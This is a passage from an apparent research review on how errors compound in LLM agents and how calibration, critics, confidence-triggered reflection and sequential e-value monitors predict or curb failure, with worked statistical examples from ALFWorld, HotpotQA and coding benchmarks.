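| GSM8K | Separate | 79.2% | 38.0% | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA | Shared | 74.0% | 29.3% | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA | Separate | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

Only the mathematics problems in a shared context show a correlation. For these, multiplying the success rates of the four positions predicts that 37.2% of chains succeed, about seven fewer chains than actually did. This is weak evidence, because even if there were no correlation anywhere, at least one of four independent 95% intervals would exclude zero about 19% of the time. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that the model may reuse reasoning from one problem in the next.

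No question in these chains requires the answer to an earlier one, so the near-zero correlations are weak evidence about agents, whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

### A household game with labelled steps

ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent must find objects, clean or heat them, and put them somewhere. It comes with a planner that can work out how many steps remain from any state. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not make the remaining plan longer. They also tried two other labels, which recorded whether the action was admissible and whether it made strict progress towards the goal.

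Qwen3.5-9B ran for 512 episodes and Llama 3.1 8B for 416, with a limit of 50 steps. Each model played 134 different games, most of them several times. Comparing runs of the same game holds task difficulty fixed. The table gives the correlation, within games, between having made no errors so far and getting the next step right.

| Label for a correct step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
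| Plan gets no longer | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| Action is admissible | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| Strict progress | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

Both models show positive dependence under the two stricter labels. Under the lenient label, Llama's interval includes zero and Qwen's barely excludes it. Llama's steps pass the lenient label 96% of the time, so there are few errors from which to measure a correlation.

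Qwen's correlation under the lenient label is 0.035 when only runs of the same game are compared, and 0.079 without that restriction. Holding difficulty fixed therefore removes more than half of the apparent dependence.

Multiplying Qwen's step success rates underestimated its chance of making no errors, as the theory predicts for positive dependence. At 20 steps, the product was 49.0%, while the actual chance was 62.2%. At 50 steps, the product was 13.9% and the actual chance was 27.4%. These figures pool all games, so the gaps reflect differences in difficulty between games as well as any effect of one step on another.

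The figures for late steps also describe a different set of runs from the figures for early steps. The easiest type of game took Qwen 16 steps on average and the hardest took 46, so hard games dominate the late steps. Few runs get that far without a mistake. Only 18 of Qwen's runs and 11 of Llama's had their first error late in the episode, too few to estimate how often an agent recovers from a late first error.

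#### After the first error

Qwen made at least one error in 201 episodes and Llama in 258. On average, the first error came 35% of the way through the episode for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models reported about 85% confidence in the action at that step. In roughly six out of ten of these episodes, the agent later undid the damage, meaning the remaining plan returned to the length it had before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's episodes with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded, compared with about 78% and 71% of their episodes without a labelled error.

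Lin and colleagues conclude that these runs fail because the agent uses up steps undoing the effects of its errors. That is plausible under a 50-step limit, but the comparison does not establish it, since agents make more errors in hard games and would fail more of those anyway. Giving the agent extra steps after an error would test this more directly.

### Planting errors

Even within one game, a correlation between errors does not prove that earlier errors cause later ones. An agent that misreads the task in its first thought may make bad moves at steps 5 and 9 without the first bad move causing the second. An experimenter can rule out such a shared cause by deciding which runs contain an error.

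Sinha and colleagues measured how errors depend on earlier steps by planting errors in the running-total task described earlier. They scored each addition separately, so a planted error did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

The experiment separates the effect of context length from the effect of earlier mistakes, and only the effect of context length shrinks as models grow. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when the record of earlier turns was free of errors, but even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 got worse when errors were planted in it.

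Sinha and colleagues call the effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking them to check their earlier answers helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled its context and its accuracy later collapsed. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped more, although this suits a running total better than a task in which early information matters later. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length did not show the effect, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers and the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the record.

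This is the strongest evidence that errors can cause later errors, but it covers only errors that spread through the text in the model's context. A real agent's mistake can also delete a file or take the agent to the wrong website. But a real environment may also return an error message that helps the agent recover, and keeping a running total involves no such feedback.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real agents by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in the shopping simulation WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because the team had to judge whether an early mistake led to the later ones and did not compare the failed runs with successful ones.

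### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

If errors made later errors more likely, or if long contexts made models less reliable, one might expect agents to do worse on long tasks than a constant risk of failure per step implies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, provides the best-known data on task length. It compares agents' success rates with the time each task takes a human. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

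*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposes a constant hazard, which would make the 80% horizon ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's measured 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter of the 50% ones, so agents fail at short tasks more often than they would under a constant hazard.

A more flexible curve, the Weibull, allows for this:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1. It appears to fall with length if κ is below 1 and to rise if κ is above 1. κ is about 0.82 when the ratio between the two horizons is four, and about 0.63 when the ratio is six.

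Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis after a new analysis put κ below 1 for every model. Most values were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans, and they did not differ clearly between newer and older models. Ord also warned that another curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so the data provide little evidence about very high reliability.

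Ruiqi Zhao showed that the fitted Weibull shape, κ, is only a lower limit on the shape of the hazard within a task. If the fit gives κ = 0.6, the shape within each task could be 0.6, 1 or 2, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fit gave κ = 0.53.

#### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice helps distinguish a mixture of easy and hard tasks from a hazard that really falls as a task goes on. In the mixture, each task has a constant hazard, so two ten-step runs carry the same risk as one 20-step run. A single run succeeds 51% of the time at ten steps and 41% at 20, and two runs of the same ten-step task both succeed 41% of the time. If all tasks were equally hard and the hazard really fell, the single-run success rates could be the same, but two ten-step runs would both succeed only 26% of the time (0.51²).

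Zhao generalises this. If m(t) is the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed, and k is the shape of the hazard within tasks, then

m(t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

According to an analysis that Zhao cites, METR's repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Another analysis found that the task length at which one run succeeds half of the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times the length at which four runs all succeed half of the time. In Zhao's model, that ratio implies a k of about 1.6, so the hazard would rise within tasks, the opposite of what the success curve alone suggests.

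That figure also assumes that the first ten minutes of a two-hour task are as hard as a task that takes only ten minutes. If long tasks are harder from the start, success falls more steeply with length and the estimate of k is too high. METR's data cannot show whether this assumption holds, because each task has only one length.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao therefore built tasks in two versions, one with 24 steps and one with 48. The model gets a starting value and two lists of numbers, and at each step must multiply the current value by a number from one list and add a number from the other. The first 24 steps are the same in both versions. In each of four preregistered experiments, models attempted 100 problems eight times at each length.

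In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The difference was 15.5 percentage points, with an interval of 10.7 to 20.1. The model did worse in the longer version on 65 of the 100 problems and better on 17. The later experiments with Qwen gave differences of 9.5 to 14 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps wrong more often, by 31.5 points, when the task continued to step 96.

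The assumption therefore fails on this task, and final success rates on tasks of different lengths do not show how risk changes during a task. Earlier mistakes cannot explain the result, because Zhao counts a run as a success only if every step so far is right. The largest part of the effect came from the model having to pick the right numbers from longer lists in the prompt.

With the settings recommended for Qwen, the two versions were equally accurate over the first six steps, and the extra errors came later. On steps 19 to 24, runs that had been correct until then failed 1.8% of the time if the task was about to end and 13.4% of the time if it continued.

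Zhao also measured the hazard within the long runs alone, which avoids comparing runs of different lengths. If a problem's hazard were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. The measured chance was about 50 percentage points below this prediction in the pilot, and for gpt-oss-20b it was 13 points below the corresponding prediction at 96 steps. On this task, the hazard therefore rises within a run for at least some problems.

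These models wrote out all the steps in one response, without tools or feedback. The results show that a step can be harder as part of a longer task even when nothing has gone wrong, much as Sinha and colleagues found with error-free records. Whether the hazard rises or falls in the software tasks that METR uses is still unknown.

### Checking forecasts along the way

If risk changes during a run, an agent's forecast of success should change with it. Lin and colleagues asked their agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task, and compared the answers with what happened. They call their measure TC-ECE, for trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. It applies the usual calibration error to forecasts from many points in a run:

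TC-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) |success rate in bin m − average forecast in bin m|

Each run contributes one forecast per checkpoint, and each forecast is paired with the run's final outcome. The forecasts are grouped into bins by value, with nₘ forecasts in bin m and n forecasts in total.

Pooling forecasts from different checkpoints can hide errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 50% chance of success, and 60 of its 100 runs succeed. By step 10, half of the runs have ended, and only 15 of the remaining 50 will succeed. If we pool the forecasts from the start and step 10, 75 of 150 were followed by success, so the 50% forecast looks accurate. But it was 10 percentage points too low at the start and 20 points too high at step 10.

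| Checkpoint | Forecasts | Average forecast | Runs that succeed | Forecast minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 50% | 60 (60%) | −10 points |
| Step 10 | 50 | 50% | 15 (30%) | +20 points |
| Pooled | 150 | 50% | 75 (50%) | 0 |

The TC-ECE is zero, although the agent is underconfident at the start and badly overconfident at step 10. Someone who relied on the forecast at step 10 would let many runs that are going to fail continue.

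Lin and colleagues found this pattern in real runs. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps, with these results:

| Step | Runs | Average forecast | Success rate | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
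| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

The forecasts fell after step 3, but the success rate fell much further, because most of the runs that were going to succeed had already finished. Recalibration, which replaced each forecast with the success rate observed for similar forecasts, cut the pooled TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the gaps between forecasts and success rates at late steps. Only 15 runs reached step 6, so the success rate there has a standard error of about 9 points.

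Late overconfidence appeared in all four tested configurations. The next table gives the gap between forecast and success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Early gap | Late gap | Pooled TC-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 | 0.209 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 | 0.650 |

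Google's Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated. Its late gap is based on only 13 forecasts. The two ALFWorld runs have much more data, and the intervals around their late gaps extend about 4 to 6 points on either side.

On ALFWorld, the agents also reported their confidence in each action, and this confidence was too low at all 50 steps. At the end of a run, the same agent was therefore underconfident about its next action but overconfident about the task, so correcting one kind of report would not correct the other.

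### Stated confidence and the step number

The simplest monitor ignores what the agent reports and uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. Lin and colleagues fitted this baseline and compared how well it ranked the checkpoints by eventual success. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
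| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs clearly better than the stated chance of success did for both models. On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated chance of success did slightly better than the step number, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's HotpotQA runs lasted 2.7 steps on average, and the step number was useless for ranking them (0.495), while both of the agent's own signals did significantly better.

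The step number predicts the outcome well on ALFWorld because successful runs stop early, so a run still going at step 40 will probably fail. This also helps to explain Llama's 0.293. Its average forecast rose from roughly 60% at early steps to over 80% at late ones, while the remaining runs became less likely to succeed. Pooling all the steps then makes high confidence look like a sign of failure, even if confident runs do no worse than others at the same step. Comparing runs at the same step would show whether the forecasts add any information beyond the step number.

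Recalibration cannot fix a ranking like this. For Llama, it brought the TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every checkpoint the same forecast of about 11%, the overall success rate across checkpoints. The AUROC was then 0.498.

The baseline must use only information available to a monitor during the run. On HotpotQA, adding the final number of steps, which is available only after the run ends, raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, because 77% of the three-step runs succeeded, compared with only 13% of the runs that reached the step limit.

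## Experiments in which the score changes what the agent does

A score that predicts failure reduces risk only if the agent acts on it, for example by asking the user, checking a fact, retrying the step, stopping, or handing over to a person. The agent needs a rule for when to act, and the developer needs evidence that runs turn out better with the rule than without it.

### Two runs with the same risk

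Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage of an action i, given the history hₜ, as

Aᵢ(hₜ) = E[U | do(i), hₜ] − E[U | continue, hₜ]

Here U measures how well the task turns out, and E is the expected value. Intervening is worthwhile if the advantage exceeds the cost of intervening. The value of asking a question, from decision theory, is the special case in which the action is to ask.

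Their example contrasts opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. Suppose one agent is about to open a file and another is about to send an email, and each has a 30% chance of having picked the wrong file or recipient. Asking the user costs $1 worth of time and always reveals a mistake. Opening the wrong file wastes 10 cents of compute, while a misdirected email does $400 of damage and can't be recalled.

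| Next action | Risk | Expected loss without asking | Cost of asking | Net benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 30% | $0.03 | $1 | −$0.97 |
| Send an email | 30% | $120 | $1 | +$119 |

No single threshold on risk suits both agents, because the one with the email should ask even if the risk is only 0.3%, and the one with the file shouldn't ask even if it is sure to be wrong.

The email also has to be checked before it is sent, but SAUP and UProp, as published, score a run only after it has finished.

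### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict at each step whether a run will fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per run.

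Vasudev and colleagues tried both interventions with and without recalibrating the critic, which makes four variants. The table gives success rates.

| Benchmark | Model | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
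| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No variant outperformed the plain agent on HotpotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 25 points on both. The small gains on ALFWorld are weak evidence of a benefit. The largest, 2.8 points, has a p-value of 0.014, but it is the best of twelve comparisons, and twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about one time in six.

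To explain these results, let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own. Let r be the share of those failures that turn into successes with the critic, and d the share of successes that turn into failures. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The threshold is therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of 4.7 points. The critic spoiled more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but there were so few of them that it still helped overall. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of this kind before anyone switches on such a system.

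The formula is an accounting identity, so it fits any result once the outcomes are known. The only way to test it is to use a pilot to predict later results. The rates r and d also include ordinary variation between runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would show r = d = 50% across two runs without a critic. Comparing two plain runs would show how much of the 56% is due to the critic.

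Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a critic that predicted failure perfectly would improve results by only 4 to 8 points, because agents handle corrections poorly partway through a task.

### Keeping the least uncertain of ten answers

Choosing among finished runs avoids that problem because it doesn't interrupt the agent. Duan and colleagues sampled ten answers for each Linux task and kept the one with the lowest uncertainty. They report that this raised success rates, and that choosing by UProp worked better than choosing by single-step scores. They don't give success rates for the chosen answers in the text. The rates for single runs were 31% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29% for Gemma 2 27B, 31% for DeepSeek-V3 and 51% for Qwen2.5 72B.

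A random choice among the ten runs would succeed, on average, as often as a single sampled run, so any gain over that rate must come from the score. UProp's lead over the single-step scores would measure what its propagation formula adds.

Duan and colleagues do not describe a comparison with majority voting, the obvious alternative when answers can be compared. If six of ten runs answer 220, a majority vote returns 220, while the lowest-uncertainty rule might return an answer that only one run gave. Voting also needs about a tenth as many generations as UProp at its default settings.

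### Confidence that stays in the agent's memory

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use an agent's stated confidence to decide when it should reconsider a step. Their method, AUQ, needs no training:

1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence from 0 to 1, and explains any doubts.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, by default 0.85, the agent carries out the action.
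3. If not, the agent reads its own explanation and makes three new attempts. It can revise each attempt up to three times while its confidence remains low.
4. AUQ adds up the confidence behind each proposed action and picks the action with the highest total.
5. The action, the confidence and the explanation all go into the history, where the model can read them at later steps.

For example, if two attempts propose opening a drawer, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, and the third proposes going to the desk with 0.9, the agent opens the drawer because its confidences add up to 1.3.

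Earlier confidence reaches later steps only as text. A note such as "I am not sure this is the right drawer" may make the model more careful, but the trigger compares only the current step's confidence with the threshold. The paper's appendix suggests multiplying the confidences to estimate whether the run is still free of errors. If the trigger used that product, an agent that reported 95% at every step would fall below the 0.85 threshold at step 4, since 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, and would reconsider every step from then on.

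#### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues tested AUQ on 140 ALFWorld games and 140 WebShop tasks.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Double-check at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Vote among six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Stored confidence only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Triggered reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| AUQ (both) | 74.3% | 42.9% |

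On ALFWorld, the agent with AUQ won 20 games that the plain agent lost, and lost 5 that the plain agent won. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.004). In the earlier formula, r is 39% and d is 6%, a far better result than the critic's with Qwen on the same benchmark. One possible reason is that AUQ intervenes before the agent acts, so there is nothing to undo.

Most of the gain comes from triggered reflection. By itself it adds 9.3 points on each benchmark, and it depends only on the confidence at one step. Storing the confidence as well adds two more successes on ALFWorld and six on WebShop, which could easily be due to chance.

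It is less clear whether the trigger helps or only the extra attempts do. Double-checking every step did worse than triggered reflection, but a double-check is a single review, while triggered reflection makes three new attempts and takes a vote. Zhang and colleagues did not include a fair control, which would run the same reflection just as often but at randomly chosen steps.

In a separate test of the threshold, with the full history available, the agent reflected on 36% of steps at 0.85 and succeeded in 87.9% of runs. At 0.9 it reflected on 77% of steps and succeeded in 92.1% of runs. Zhang and colleagues consider 0.9 the best trade-off, but reflecting on that many steps isn't very selective. Their count of API calls in this test almost exactly matches the number of reflections, so they apparently counted each reflection as one call, although it takes at least three generations. The agent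 therefore needs at least 2.1 generations per step at 0.85 and 3.3 at 0.9, compared with one for a plain agent and six for the voting baseline. Shorter runs offset some of this extra computation. In games that both agents won, AUQ took 13.7 steps on average and the plain agent 16.2.

Reflection can also make an agent more confident without making it right. It raised stated confidence more than 90% of the time, and often raised it more in runs that later failed. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had correctly found a pen, but its confidence was slightly too low, so it reflected. It then wondered whether the pen was a pencil, searched a drawer, and ran out of steps.

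A trigger based on stated confidence also depends on the agent expressing doubt. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, when asked about finished attempts at 100 software tasks, predicted success 73% of the time on average, while the true success rate was 35%.

### Retrying, verifying and asking

In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues used a simplified version of SAUP to decide when a coding agent should resample a step. They replaced SAUP's learned distances with signals available through a commercial interface and set the weights by hand. With GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, success rates on SWE-Rebench rose by up to 15.6 points, and the agents took 1.2 to 3 times as long.

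This is the most direct evidence that a propagated score can improve outcomes, but the results do not separate the effect of the score from the effect of the extra attempts. Resampling at random steps, or whenever a single step looked uncertain, might produce much of the same gain. Almeida and colleagues also report that the average uncertainty of a run fell by 6% to 20%. That is weaker evidence, because replacing the least certain steps tends to lower this average whether or not the new steps are better.

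*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* found the opposite for single pieces of code. Regenerating code when the model was uncertain lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 configurations, by 3 to 10 points. Regeneration guided by verification raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points on one benchmark and 8 to 20 on the other. Both policies regenerate code, so extra computation alone cannot explain the difference.

A score can be informative and still cause this kind of harm. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 programs right and flags 30 as uncertain. Half of the flagged programs are wrong, compared with only 5 of the other 70. But the flagged problems are hard, and if new attempts succeed only 40% of the time, regenerating all 30 programs leaves 12 right instead of 15, and overall accuracy falls to 77%. Verification helps by identifying which of the 30 are already right, so that the agent can keep them.

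Asking the user can bring in information that resampling cannot. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tests coding agents on software problems whose descriptions lack details. A multi-agent system that decides for itself when to ask solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single-agent setup. With the full description, an agent solved 70.8%, so the questions recovered most of what was missing. The system also asked more questions on harder problems. However, it differs from the single-agent setup in its structure as well as its questions. Testing the uncertainty estimate itself would require a comparison with the same system asking the same number of questions at random moments.

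### Stopping a run early

Stopping a run that would fail saves the compute it would have gone on to use, but doesn't turn it into a success. Some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. *StopLoss* (2026) therefore evaluates its stopping rule by cost per retained success, which accounts for both the monitoring overhead and the lost successes.

Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 succeed, so each success costs $2.50. A monitor that costs $5 in total stops 30 of the 60 failing runs halfway through, along with 4 that would have succeeded. The total cost falls to $88, but only 36 runs now succeed, so each success costs $2.44, about 2% less than without the monitor.

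A good result may also come from the stopping rule rather than the score. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) separates the two by giving different stopping rules the same failure predictor. A similar test of a trajectory score such as SAUP would keep the stopping rule fixed and replace SAUP with an average of step scores.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose that at each step, 5% of successful runs have a score above the alarm threshold. A monitor that checks the score once stops 5% of these runs. If it checks after each of 20 steps, and the alarms are independent across steps, it stops 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The true figure is lower if the alarms tend to occur in the same runs, as they do when the score changes slowly.

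The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted loss of successful runs among the checks. If a monitor checks five times and each check stops at most 2% of the successful runs, at least 90% survive all five. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) divides the allowance between early rounds to save as much compute as possible. Small classifiers compute its score from the model's internal activations, and they predict failure from the first round. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the method saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much compute as the best single check. Monitors that used only the agent's visible behaviour did worse.

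Sharing the allowance among many checks leaves little for each, so a total of 5% split across 100 checks gives each one only 0.05%. The developer also has to know the maximum number of checks in advance.

### A test that allows checking at any time

A sequential test keeps a running total of evidence that remains valid however often someone checks it. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains the idea through a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the run will succeed, staking part of their current wealth at each step. If the hypothesis is true and the bets are fair, the gambler's wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that it ever reaches 1/α times its starting value is then at most α. An alarm that goes off at 20 times the starting wealth therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5% over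 the whole run, whatever its length. An ordinary p-value assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so it loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking and stops when the result looks bad.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, built a working test of this kind for agents. A second model, the verifier, scores the run after every step. The gambler's wealth is

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

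where S₁ to Sₜ are the scores so far, p₀ is their probability in runs that fail, and p₁ is their probability in runs that succeed.

Suppose the verifier labels each step good or bad, independently of the other steps. It labels 20% of the steps "bad" in successful runs and 60% in failing ones. Each "bad" multiplies M by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each "good" by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The bet is fair because the average multiplier in a successful run is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. A run labeled bad, bad, good, bad, bad takes M from 1 to 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5, so the alarm goes off at the fifth step. An alarm at the first "bad" would stop 99% of successful 20-step runs.

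#### Unknown probabilities

In practice nobody knows p₀ and p₁. Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step to estimate the chance of success, g, from the scores so far. If a share π of past runs succeeded, then

Mₜ ≈ [(1 − g)/g] × [π/(1 − π)]

With π = 60% and g = 30%, for example, M is 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5.

These estimates contain errors, so an alarm level of 1/α no longer guarantees the false alarm rate. Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the level from a second group of past runs. They record the highest value of M in each successful run and choose a level that few of these maxima exceed. Using the maximum over the whole run accounts for repeated checking. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the guarantee is now weaker. It holds with high probability over the choice of past runs, which could by chance be unrepresentative.

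This second group must contain at least 116 successful runs for an overall false alarm rate of 5% with the settings Sadhuka and colleagues use. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. The new runs must also resemble the past ones, so a different model or a new type of task would require new data.

#### How well it works

Sadhuka and colleagues tested *E-valuator* on six sets of questions and mathematics problems, with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model. The table gives results for HotpotQA at a permitted false alarm rate of 40%.

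| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Latest score, level set from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| *E-valuator* | 31% | 78% |

The last two rows compare a per-step score with one that accumulates evidence, under the same guarantee. The accumulating score caught more than twice as many failures. This is partly because the per-step rule used only 12 points of its 40-point allowance, perhaps because the verifier's stated probabilities take few distinct values.

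*E-valuator* reduces token use modestly. On one set of mathematics problems, it used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Randomly refusing 16% of the problems would keep about 84% of the correct answers with about the same number of tokens. On its best dataset, *E-valuator* kept up to 90% of the correct answers with 80% of the tokens, a clearer advantage over random refusal.

Many of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its false alarm rate is low, if most runs would succeed. For example, if 900 of 1,000 runs would succeed, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate that catches half of the failures raises 45 false alarms and 50 correct ones.

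The guarantee does limit the damage an intervention can do. Until the first alarm, a monitored run is the same as an unmonitored one, so the intervention can spoil an otherwise successful run only if an alarm goes off. A false alarm rate of 5% therefore keeps d, the share of successes lost, at or below 5%. MiniMax lost 25 points or more on HotpotQA, but with a critic limited in this way it would have lost at most about 3. The guarantee doesn't cover the share of failures that the intervention rescues, which only a trial can measure.
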